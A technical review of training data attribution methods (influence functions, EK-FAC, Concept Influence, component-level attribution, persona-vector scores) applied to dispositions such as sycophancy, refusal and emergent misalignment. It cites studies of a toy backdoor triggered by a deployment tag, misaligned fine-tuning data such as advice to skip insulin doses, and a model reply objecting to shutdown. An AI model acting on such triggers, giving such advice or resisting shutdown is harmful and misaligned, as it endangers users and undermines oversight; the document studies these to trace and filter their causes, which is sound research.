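# Attributing model behaviour to concepts, groups of training data and training stages instead of single examples

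## What per-example influence measures and where it struggles

Training data attribution estimates how much different parts of a model's training data contributed to its behaviour. Developers want these estimates for debugging models, choosing training data and compensating the data's owners. Most methods take one output of a language model and rank the training examples (short documents, or instructions paired with responses) by how much each one raised the probability of that output. This works well for finding where a model learned a fact, such as the height of Mount Everest, but less well for questions about dispositions (tendencies that show across many prompts), such as refusal or sycophancy, which is agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

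Language models acquire dispositions over several training stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate responses to a smaller set of instructions. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen earlier copy of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

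### The counterfactual and its approximation

An example's influence is usually defined as the change in some chosen model quantity, typically the log-probability of one test output, when the model is retrained without that example. Computing it directly takes one full training run per example, which is infeasible for a corpus of millions of documents. The result would also be noisy, since two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to randomness among the reasons to doubt the leave-one-out target itself.

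An influence function replaces the second training run with a derivative. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Suppose that a training example z gets a little extra weight ε in the training loss. The trained parameters θ shift slightly, and for small ε the shift is proportional to ε. Removing one example out of N corresponds to ε = −1/N. The influence of z on a model quantity f, per unit of extra weight, is then

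influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

The first factor is the test gradient, which lists how f changes as each parameter moves. The last factor, the training gradient, lists the same for the loss L on example z. The formula has a minus sign because training steps go against this gradient. With only these two factors, the formula would be a dot product, and an example would score highly whenever the step that lowers its loss also raises f.

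The inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, sits between them and corrects for curvature. One example's push barely moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrains them there, but it moves them much further in nearly flat directions. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, equal pushes produce shifts in the ratio 1 to 100.

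The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Older solvers avoid constructing it, but they need up to thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a faster approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers as independent, which splits the matrix into one block per layer. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, it builds the block from an M × M matrix of how the layer's inputs vary together and a P × P matrix of how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Inverting these two small matrices is enough to invert the block. EK-FAC then measures how much the gradients vary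 along each of the block's principal directions and corrects the scale accordingly. It only has to be fitted once per model and can then be reused for every query. In tests on models of up to 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older solver and far faster, and the team then applied it to models of up to 52 billion.

EK-FAC does not reduce the other large computation, which is taking the gradient of every candidate training example. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate that ranking the pretraining data for a single query takes about as much compute as pretraining itself. They therefore sampled 5 million documents and processed about 80 queries together.

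The formula also does not exactly match the counterfactual that motivates it, because its derivation assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss. Developers stop training large models well before that, and the curvature at the stopping point can be zero or negative in some directions. The standard fix replaces the curvature matrix with one that has no negative eigenvalues and adds a damping constant. The formula then approximates how the model would respond to extra weight on the example if a penalty kept its parameters and outputs close to their present values. Grosse and colleagues validated their scores against this local response, not against retraining, and left open how well it captures real training.

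### One output in place of a tendency

To apply the formula to sycophancy, we have to choose f, which is usually the log-probability of one sycophantic reply. The gradient of f sums over all the reply's tokens, so it also reflects the reply's topic, format and vocabulary. A training example can score highly because it shares any of these with the reply.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives a case from experiments on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025, when they showed that fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Kowal's team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a dataset in which half the examples expressed misaligned opinions, then asked it about getting revenge. The model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity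 verification, privacy concerns and freedom of speech laws.

To see what kind of training data the influence function credited for this reply, the team sorted the data by the activations it produces in a language model. Activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. Researchers commonly interpret them with linear probes or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labels such as "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic". Its weights form a concept direction, a vector along which the property grows or shrinks. An SAE needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions, called features, such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them, and people then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them. For the revenge reply, the features with the most influence included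 legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. The legal terms match asides in the reply, but none of the three features relates to violence. This is a single query from a paper that proposes an alternative, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

Older evidence suggests that the problem shrinks as models grow. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training sequences that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For their 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 sequences shared little more than short strings with the reply; one was a news item about a governing coalition with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences were a scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay and a passage about a man close to death in a desert. The larger models were still oddly sensitive to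 form. A sequence lost nearly all its influence if the phrase related to the completion came before the phrase related to the prompt.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in a more controlled experiment, though only on small models of the GPT-2 type. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus after removing every sentence they could find with a given property. They kept the queries that only the first model got right, for which a good ranking should put the removed sentences near the top. For facts from Wikipedia, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. For grammar, the best method's top ten contained the right construction up to 86% of the time for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% of the time for reflexives like "himself".

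Much of the rest was indirect support rather than error, in the way that "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model with "the boy hurt himself". The result about the choice of f is more telling. For reflexives, and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not reliably recover the property. It was also necessary to subtract the influence on a minimally different incorrect sentence. A single output therefore does not determine which of its properties the ranking will explain. Grammar offers pairs of sentences that differ in one word, but a sycophantic reply and an honest one usually differ in many.

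Rankings of fine-tuning data can be even stranger. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of benign ones. When half the data was harmful, the example that three influence methods ranked first was harmful in 92.5 to 95% of cases. When 8% was harmful, the figure fell to between 0.1 and 7.3%, while a plain comparison of activations stayed near 98%. For a reply about insider trading, one influence method ranked advice on recycling paper first. The datasets were tiny and none of the three methods was EK-FAC, so the results are weak evidence about the best current estimators. Li's team also raised a more basic objection, that the formula measures an example's effect through changes in the parameters, which need not produce matching changes in behaviour.

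The obvious remedy is to average over many outputs. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Their f was the mean log-likelihood of abstaining responses to 300 queries. Some of the examples it ranked highly made sense, such as a refusal to supply a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. They then selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from either end of the ranking and retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with those examples either deleted or given double weight. Even with f averaged over many queries, the effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. The ranking did contain some information, because rewriting the responses in the selected examples changed abstention more than rewriting those in randomly chosen examples.

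### Influence spread over many examples

Deletion can fail because the scores are wrong. It can also fail with correct scores if the behaviour has a diffuse cause, meaning one spread over many training examples that have no measurable effect individually. Luo and colleagues did not separate these two explanations.

Grosse and colleagues found that a small fraction of training sequences accounted for a disproportionate share of the influence, but that even these sequences each contributed little. The highest scores followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but far less rare than under a bell curve. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. They suspected that this measure understates the concentration, because it leaves out negative scores that would cancel some of the noise. But 1%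 of millions of sequences is still tens of thousands. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In the eight queries for which the team plotted the distribution, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, although the completions contained far more information than that. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language companion to the paper, places typical behaviour between splicing together a handful of examples and drawing on millions of them.

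How widely influence is spread across training documents depends on the task. Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematics in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually mattered much less for the mathematics. A document that helped with one mathematical problem also tended to help with others of the same type, which was not true of factual questions. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger, but almost never for the mathematics. Like a disposition, a mathematical procedure shows up across many prompts, and the list of influential documents explained the mathematics less well than the facts.

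Repetition also makes the right documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on sets in which between 1 and 50 differently worded documents taught each invented fact. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that each attribution method ranked in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, another gradient-based method. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries reduced TRAK's share almost to zero.

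Much of that loss turned out to be avoidable. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the document's score averages over all its tokens. The standard loss makes this worse because it multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives the token, so well-learned tokens contribute almost nothing. When Yu's team removed this factor and kept only each document's highest-scoring tokens, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Some apparently thin influence is therefore an artefact of how methods compute the score. It is less clear whether the same changes would help with dispositions, because each document in the experiment stated its fact outright, while an example that makes a model slightly more sycophantic may have no such tokens to pick out. On a separate benchmark of real-world facts, changing the loss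 helped considerably, but selecting tokens made little difference.

More accurate influence scores would not make a single example's effect any larger. In an invented case, a fine-tuning set has 200,000 examples, of which 20,000 each add 0.001 percentage points to the model's rate of sycophantic answers and the rest add nothing. If the effects add up, which they need not do in real groups of examples, the 20,000 together raise the rate by 20 points. An evaluation with a standard error of 0.5 points would easily detect that increase, but not the effect of any one example.

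| Examples removed | Change in the rate (percentage points) | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random from the whole set | 0.01, on average | 0.02 |
| Top 100 of a perfect ranking | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 contributing examples | 1 | 2 |
| All 20,000 contributing examples | 20 | 40 |

The perfect ranking beats random choice by a factor of ten, but both effects are too small for the evaluation to detect. A larger evaluation is only a limited solution. If the rate is near 30%, a standard error of 0.5 points requires about 8,400 independent prompts, and a change of 0.1 points would equal two standard errors only with about 840,000. Someone who removed the top 100 examples, retrained and found no change might conclude that the fine-tuning data was not responsible, when it accounts for 20 points.

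The ranked list of examples depends on three choices. The first is what f measures, which can be the probability of a single output or the strength of a concept direction or feature inside the model. The second is whether to attribute the behaviour to one example, a group of examples, or a direction that many examples' gradients share. The third is which part of training to examine. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from a fine-tuned assistant's replies but computed influence only for pretrained models. Their results therefore concern how the model became able to produce such a reply before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave that reply instead of another.

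## Influence on a concept or an internal part of the model

The influence formula works for any quantity f that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, not only the probability of a text. Three methods from 2026 instead choose an f inside the model. One uses the strength of a concept direction, another the output of a single attention head, and the third the coefficients of a small regression that predicts when the model will refuse. All three still give each training example its own score.

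### The strength of a concept

Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues propose, starts from a concept direction v at one layer of the model. If a(x) is the activation vector at that layer for an input x, the strength of the concept is the dot product f_v(x) = v · a(x). Substituting this for f gives

influence of z on the concept = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Only the first factor differs from the ordinary formula. By the chain rule it equals Jᵀv, where the matrix J gives the rate at which each component of the activation changes with each parameter. The vector v is the same for every input, so x affects this factor only through J. A reply's topic and wording can still affect the ranking, but a training example no longer scores highly just because it makes the reply's exact words more probable.

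The substitution can miss a training example's effect on later layers, because parameters there cannot affect an activation at an earlier layer and so have zero gradients. With EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent, an example that made a model more sycophantic only through its later layers would get a score of zero. Kowal's team measured the concept at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

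The user has to supply the direction, the layer and the test inputs. The direction can be the weights of a linear probe or an SAE feature. Kowal's team used persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy from a 2025 Anthropic project. To choose test inputs, they had an LLM judge rate the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of questions, then averaged the gradients over the few answers that showed the trait most strongly. In this form, the method needs a model that already behaves badly and a way to recognise that behaviour.

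Choosing the direction and layer is hard because a probe can find a property that the model represents but does not use. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) found an example while studying refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts as a candidate refusal direction. Layer 7 separated the two kinds of prompt most clearly, but when they removed the direction there, the model still refused 9 of 16 harmful prompts. At layer 10, where the separation was slightly weaker, removing the direction ended all the refusals, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless prompts. Someone who picked the layer by probe accuracy would have traced the training data that shaped a direction that refusal only partly depends on.

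Directions can also move during training. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, fine-tuned an image model to recognise individual gorillas and looked for a direction that tracks the animal's sex. They found one both before and after fine-tuning, and the two worked about equally well, but in the final layer their cosine similarity was only about 0.25, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Fine-tuning a language model briefly on a small dataset may move its directions much less. Still, Concept Influence holds v fixed, so a direction found in the original model may no longer track the concept in the fine-tuned one.

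Researchers can sometimes find the direction without naming the concept first. In a toy experiment, Kowal's team fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then trained crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn features across several layers, and picked out the features that appeared only after this fine-tuning. Ranking the training examples by their influence on these features separated the tagged examples from the clean ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, against about 0.5 for a random order. But every tagged example contained the same string, which makes them far easier to find than the sources of a disposition.

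### Filtering data for emergent misalignment

Kowal's team mainly tested the method on emergent misalignment. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each half benign and half misaligned: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. In the medical data, one misaligned reply encourages someone with diabetes to skip every third dose of insulin. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset for one epoch, and an LLM judge scored the results for "evil" and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

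They then ranked the training examples with Concept Influence, ordinary influence functions and two scores that need less compute and compare an example's activations with the direction. To test each ranking, they retrained the model twice, once without the highest-ranked examples and once on those examples alone. An accurate ranking should lower the trait score in the first case and raise it in the second.

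For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset. On insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 10 for the selected subset, compared with roughly 1 for the full dataset. For sycophancy in Qwen, one of the scores that takes less compute did better than Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice, though both beat influence functions. Llama did not become misaligned after training on insecure code, so that dataset provides little evidence about the rankings for Llama.

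The paper's abstract claims only "comparable performance" to influence functions, while its main text claims better performance across all domains and traits. The abstract's wording fits the results of a second experiment, on real conversations between people and an assistant. In that experiment, Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions when the team kept very small subsets of the data, although the gap was within the error bars, and did better when they kept more than 10%. The evidence that Concept Influence is better therefore comes mostly from the four synthetic datasets.

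Those datasets are also easier than a natural case, because half of the examples are openly misaligned and a ranking could do well just by telling the two halves apart. This could also explain the result with the top 10 to 20%, since such a ranking would select almost only misaligned examples, while the full dataset is half benign. Kowal's team observed that some misaligned examples were worse than others, but measuring how well a ranking captures this would require a comparison with randomly chosen misaligned examples. Each retraining run removed or kept many examples at once, so the experiment tested the ranking as a whole and not the score of any single example.

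Concept Influence and influence functions often ranked training examples differently, with correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 between their scores, except on medical advice. Concept Influence generally matched the two activation scores, which take little compute, more closely, even though it uses the same training gradients and curvature correction as influence functions. In these experiments, the choice of target affected the ranking more than the curvature correction did.

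The two rankings can have a low correlation without either being wrong, because one estimates effects on the probability of a few replies and the other estimates effects on the strength of a direction, and a training example can affect these differently. The retraining results suggest that the direction is a better guide to what the judge measures. But the direction and the judging procedure both come from the persona vectors project, so they may both reflect the same particular idea of what "evil" means.

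For the reply about revenge, Concept Influence pointed to features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. None is specifically about revenge, but they fit the trait better than the features found by ordinary influence functions, which were unrelated to violence. Kowal's team also note that the top feature's score under Concept Influence was nearly 2,000 times the top score under influence functions. This ratio means little, because one score measures changes in an activation and the other measures changes in a log-probability.

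### The output of one attention head

A concept direction describes what a layer represents, but it does not identify which component is responsible. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) compute influence on individual components instead. Their main example is the induction head, a type of attention head. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that lets each token draw information from earlier ones. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head finds the first A and raises the probability that B comes next. Many researchers think these heads are important for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

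The method requires choosing a metric, a parameter subspace and a probe function. The metric identifies the component and the period of training in which it forms. For induction heads, Chen's team gave the model a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens twice in a row and measured the attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its counterpart in the first. This score is around 0.1 early in training and reaches 0.4 to 0.5 once the head has formed.

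The parameter subspace is the set of parameters that belong to the component. An induction head has four matrices, two that determine where it attends and two that determine what it copies. Finally, the probe function takes the place of f. For induction heads, it is the amount that the head's output directly adds to the score of the correct next token in synthetic repeated sequences. The formula becomes

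influence of z on the component = −∇f_probe(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ), with every factor restricted to the component's parameters

The probe function needs to measure the component's full behaviour. When Chen's team used one that measured only where the head attends, the sequences it selected had a weaker effect on the head's formation. Restricting the calculation to one component takes much less computation, but it ignores indirect effects. For example, induction heads rely on earlier heads that attend to the previous token, and a sequence that strengthens only those earlier heads is not counted as an influence. The restriction is also harder to interpret for SAE features, where the paper proposes using the SAE's own weights, which training the language model does not change.

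Chen's team tested the method by intervening in pretraining. They trained four models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters, on the original data in the original order. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000. In one run, they ignored the gradients of the selected sequences. In another, they inserted extra copies of those sequences at step 900. Ignoring the sequences delayed or suppressed the head, and duplicating them made it form earlier. Doing the same with random sequences had little effect. The team found the same pattern at all four sizes and for heads that attend to the previous token.

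Many of the selected sequences look like junk, such as blocks of encoded data inside XML files, database rows, or the string "Aczg" repeated many times. Their repetition makes sense for a head that copies repeated patterns. To check whether repetition alone explained the result, the team built a control set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and similar sources. This set had a weaker effect than the selected sequences.

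Chen's team overstate their findings when they interpret the deletion runs as evidence that the selected sequences are necessary for the head. In their later results, the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without those sequences. The influential sequences were also spread evenly over training, and those from earlier or later steps could replace those from the middle of the head's formation. When the team ignored a random 95% of all sequences in the window, the induction score still rose. They concluded that the head develops by steady accumulation and that influential sequences mostly change how fast it forms.

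The 95% run shows that the head does not depend on any particular small set of sequences. Because it removed sequences at random and not the most influential ones, it does not show what would happen if a corpus contained no repetitive text. A rough calculation, which ignores negative scores, helps to reconcile the 95% run with the deletion runs. The top 10% of sequences account for up to half of all positive influence. Deleting them leaves as little as half of the influence spread over 90% of the sequences, so the average push towards the head can fall to about 56% of its original strength. Deleting sequences at random leaves the average unchanged. Even with 95% gone, a batch of 1,024 sequences still has about 50 left, enough for a noisier estimate of the same average.

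Even if no particular sequence matters, the ranking may still show what kind of text does. Chen's team gave the 2,000 top sequences for the smallest model to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted their patterns and wrote programs that generate new text with the same structure. Inserting this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the training window by 10 to 16% in all four models. In the 160-million-parameter model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, but only to 0.521 when the patterns came from that model's own top sequences. The increase across models came from a kind of structure that many documents share.

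A single head is also an unreliable proxy for an ability. In the smallest model, the interventions moved the induction heads in roughly the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others became stronger, as if they had taken over its role. A ranking for one head could therefore wrongly predict how copying in general will change. In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and Chen's team present this as causal evidence that the heads support it. But repetitive text could also improve in-context learning in other ways, and the team accept that hidden confounders remain possible. The largest model in these retraining tests is very small by current standards. For models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, the team only inspected the top-ranked sequences.

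### A regression that predicts refusal

Nobody has identified a component that produces refusal the way an induction head produces copying. Habibi and colleagues therefore fit a simple equation, which they call a symbolic policy, to predict refusal from SAE features. They then ask how each training example changes the equation's coefficients.

They began with 75 features from layer 10 whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. For each of several thousand evaluation prompts, they recorded the activations of these features (the matrix X) and the log-probability that the model's reply begins with "I can't" (the vector Y). They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients:

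W = U⁻¹XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

Each coefficient in W gives the change in predicted refusal as one feature becomes more active. Next, they took 200 fine-tuning examples, of which 100 paired a harmful prompt with a refusal and 100 paired a harmless prompt with a helpful answer. For each example, they took a single gradient step from the original model and measured the changes ΔX and ΔY on the evaluation prompts. The coefficients then change by approximately

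ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY − ΔU·W) + U⁻¹XᵀΔY, where ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX

The first term is the feature pathway, in which the model represents the prompts differently. The second is the output pathway, in which the model refuses more or less often given the same features. The formula has no inverse Hessian of the training loss, so the result describes the first step of training on an example, not the effect of giving that example more weight in a finished model.

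One feature responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. Its coefficient is −3.14, so the regression predicts less refusal when it is active. This reflects a real weakness in the model, which refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that activated the feature most, against a baseline of 42.9%. Examples with refusals raised the coefficient more than examples with helpful answers. Both kinds of example changed the feature's activation by similar amounts, so the difference came from the output pathway. An ordinary influence score would not have separated these effects.

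The regression itself predicts refusal poorly, though. Habibi's team compared its accuracy on new prompts with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome:

| Evaluation prompts | Accuracy of the regression | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| 5,326 harmful | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| 3,986 harmful, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |

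The method would miss an example that changes refusal a great deal through features the regression leaves out. Individual coefficients can also mislead. In five of the six regressions that Habibi's team fitted, the largest positive coefficient belonged to a feature for general requests for information. In the raw data, this feature is associated with less refusal, and the team treats the positive sign as an artefact of the regression.

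A similar problem may affect one of the paper's main findings, that single examples often affect unrelated features. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog raised the coefficient of a feature for violent scenes, as expected, but also those of features for ethnic groups and everyday editing requests. Some of these effects could be real, since examples share the model's parameters. But the regression has no intercept, so if a training step makes "I can't" more likely for every prompt, the change has to appear in the coefficients. The team selected features whose coefficients changed unusually much compared with their changes for other training examples, which removes some of this effect but probably not all.

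Habibi's team then used the method to choose which of the 200 examples to remove before fine-tuning. An automatic rule, based on each example's total score, removed 86. In a second version, two of the authors reviewed 48 refusals that had moved the regression in an unexpected direction. They removed the 34 for which none of the ten most affected features was both relevant to the prompt and moving the right way. An LLM judge assessed the resulting models on 200 prompts:

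| Fine-tuning data | Refusals / helpful answers | Harmful prompts refused, of 100 | Harmless prompts refused, of 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All examples | 100 / 100 | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| After automatic removal | 53 / 61 | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| After human review | 66 / 100 | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Human review improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points (9 of 200 prompts) over training on everything, while the automatic rule improved it by one prompt. On a separate measure, based on the probability of "I can't" over 5,000 prompts, human review gained 2.4 points and the automatic rule lost 0.1.

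It is unclear whether the method caused the larger gain. Human review removed a third of the refusals and none of the helpful answers, and a model trained on fewer refusals will probably refuse fewer harmless prompts, whichever refusals are removed. Removing 34 random refusals would have tested this, but Habibi's team acknowledge that they did not include that control. They also used only one random seed, and the prompts for selecting examples overlapped with those for evaluating the models. The original model was still slightly more accurate than any of the fine-tuned ones, although it refused far fewer harmful prompts.

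The automatic rule may have done badly partly because of how it adds up the changes in the regression's coefficients. It multiplies each coefficient's change by the coefficient's current value, sums the results, and treats a higher score as movement towards refusal. But most of the large coefficients are negative, and an example that moves one of them towards zero lowers the score even though it makes the regression predict more refusal.

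### Concepts that survive without their top examples

The induction heads formed even without the sequences that most encouraged them. An older study of image models found something similar for concepts. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for concepts such as "snakes" on the layers of an image classifier, then used TRAK to estimate which training images most affected the probes' predictions. They trained the network and its probes 20 times to get stable estimates.

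Konz and colleagues next removed the 10,000 top images for a concept and retrained the network. The concept stayed in the same place in the network, and its probing sparsity, roughly how few units a probe needs to detect it, did not change. They took this as some evidence that a concept draws diffusely on many examples. However, they removed less than 1% of the training set, ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images. Location and sparsity are also coarse measures, since the concept's direction could have rotated without changing either.

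This result, like the failed deletions for abstention, does not settle whether the scores were wrong or the concept has a diffuse cause. The induction-head result is more informative. The selected sequences changed how fast the heads formed and random sequences did not, so the scores contained real information, but the heads still formed without the selected sequences.

An influence score is a derivative that assumes all the other examples stay in place. It can accurately measure how strongly an example pushes the model towards a concept without showing whether the model would learn the concept without that example. If developers remove the top-ranked examples for a concept that many others also support, the model still learns it from the rest, but later. A measurement during training will show this delay, while one at the end may show no difference. For such a concept, the ranking shows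 which examples make the model learn it sooner.

In the gorilla study, Nolting and colleagues calculated how much each training image contributed to the direction for an animal's sex. Images of blackbacks, maturing males that are hard to tell from females by sight, contributed disproportionately. But removing all the images of any one gorilla and refitting the probe barely changed how well it worked on new animals. Listing images by contribution shows what the direction consists of, whereas removing them tests what it depends on. This test is weaker than retraining because the researchers refitted only the probe, not the underlying network.

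In Kowal's filtering experiment, by contrast, removing the top examples did reduce misalignment. Its datasets were small, training lasted one epoch, and the misaligned half of the data was the main source of the trait. Without that half, little in the remaining data encouraged misalignment. Pretraining on a large corpus is the opposite case, with repeated text in every batch. Sycophancy could fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on how many examples reward it and in how many training stages.

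A score for each example is not enough to tell which case applies. In the tests on language models, every successful intervention changed a whole set of examples, from the 34 refusals in Habibi's experiment to the 100,000 sequences in Chen's. The sum of the individual scores predicts the effect of removing such a set only if the examples do not substitute for one another, and the results on induction heads suggest that they often do.

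## Scoring training data by its activations

Concept Influence needs a gradient for every training example, which usually takes most of the compute on a large dataset. Another family of methods uses less compute by running each example through the model and measuring how far its activations lie along a concept direction. These methods need only the original model, so developers can compute the scores before any fine-tuning. But the scores leave out most of what lets an influence estimate approximate how the model would behave if its training data had been different. How much less accurate this makes them depends on the data.

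### Persona vectors and projection difference

Kowal and colleagues took their directions, and one of their low-compute scores, from the persona vectors project that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2025. To extract the vector for a trait, that team had a language model write questions that could elicit the trait and pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its absence. The model under study answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. At each layer, the team averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, then subtracted the mean for responses without the trait from the mean for responses with it. They used the vector from the layer where adding it to the activations changed the model's behaviour most.

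To score a training example with prompt p and response r, they also had the original model write its own response r′ to the same prompt. If a(p, r) is the average activation over the response's tokens, the score is

projection difference = v · [a(p, r) − a(p, r′)]

The model's own response is used as a baseline, because training on a flattering reply does little to make a model more sycophantic if it would have flattered the user anyway.

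The projection difference, averaged over a dataset, predicts how fine-tuning on that dataset will shift the trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the project's correlations as strong. But errors on single examples average out, so a correlation across datasets could hold even if the score ranked the examples within each dataset badly.

The prediction also assumes that the vector keeps its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for OLMo 3, an open model with public intermediate checkpoints. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant towards the same traits. However, a vector may not track the same trait in every kind of conversation. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested whether the sycophancy direction could distinguish advice that mainly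 pushed back against the user from advice with no pushback. Given one random reply of each kind, the direction ordered them correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From influence to a dot product

Kowal's team derive the projection difference from Concept Influence and call it a first-order approximation. The derivation makes four simplifications, and only the first is standard in work on influence functions. It replaces the curvature matrix H with the identity:

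influence of z on the concept ≈ −∇f_v(x)ᵀ · ∇L(z, θ)

This still measures the change in the concept's strength on the test input x, per unit of step size, after one small step of plain gradient descent on z. It leaves out the correction for how strongly the rest of the data counteracts each change to the parameters. Kowal and colleagues note that other researchers have had mixed results with this simplification.

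The chain rule then splits the training gradient into two parts. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z's activation at the concept's layer. Let J_x and J_z be the matrix J of activation derivatives from Concept Influence, computed for x and for z. The approximation becomes

−vᵀ · M · g, where M = J_x J_zᵀ

This rewriting loses nothing, because parameters in later layers don't affect the concept. A training step on text z changes parameters that the model also uses for text x, and the matrix M converts the push on z's activation into the resulting shift in x's activation.

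The second simplification sets M to the identity, which leaves −v · g. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign, but it is necessary because g points towards higher loss and training moves the other way. The formula no longer includes the test input. It would therefore predict that training on a recipe and training on a threat have the same effect on a question about revenge, if the two examples had the same g. The only reason Kowal and colleagues give for this step is efficiency.

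Dropping M would barely change the ranking if M were about the same for every training example, but some evidence suggests that it varies. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning on narrow data. The shifts on training and evaluation prompts were moderately to highly similar, and more so where the two sets' activations overlapped. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each evaluation prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. In all twelve settings, the more distant prompts were less likely to produce misaligned replies after fine-tuning. Both results are correlational, but they suggest that dropping M distorts the ranking least when the training data resembles the prompts that developers care about.

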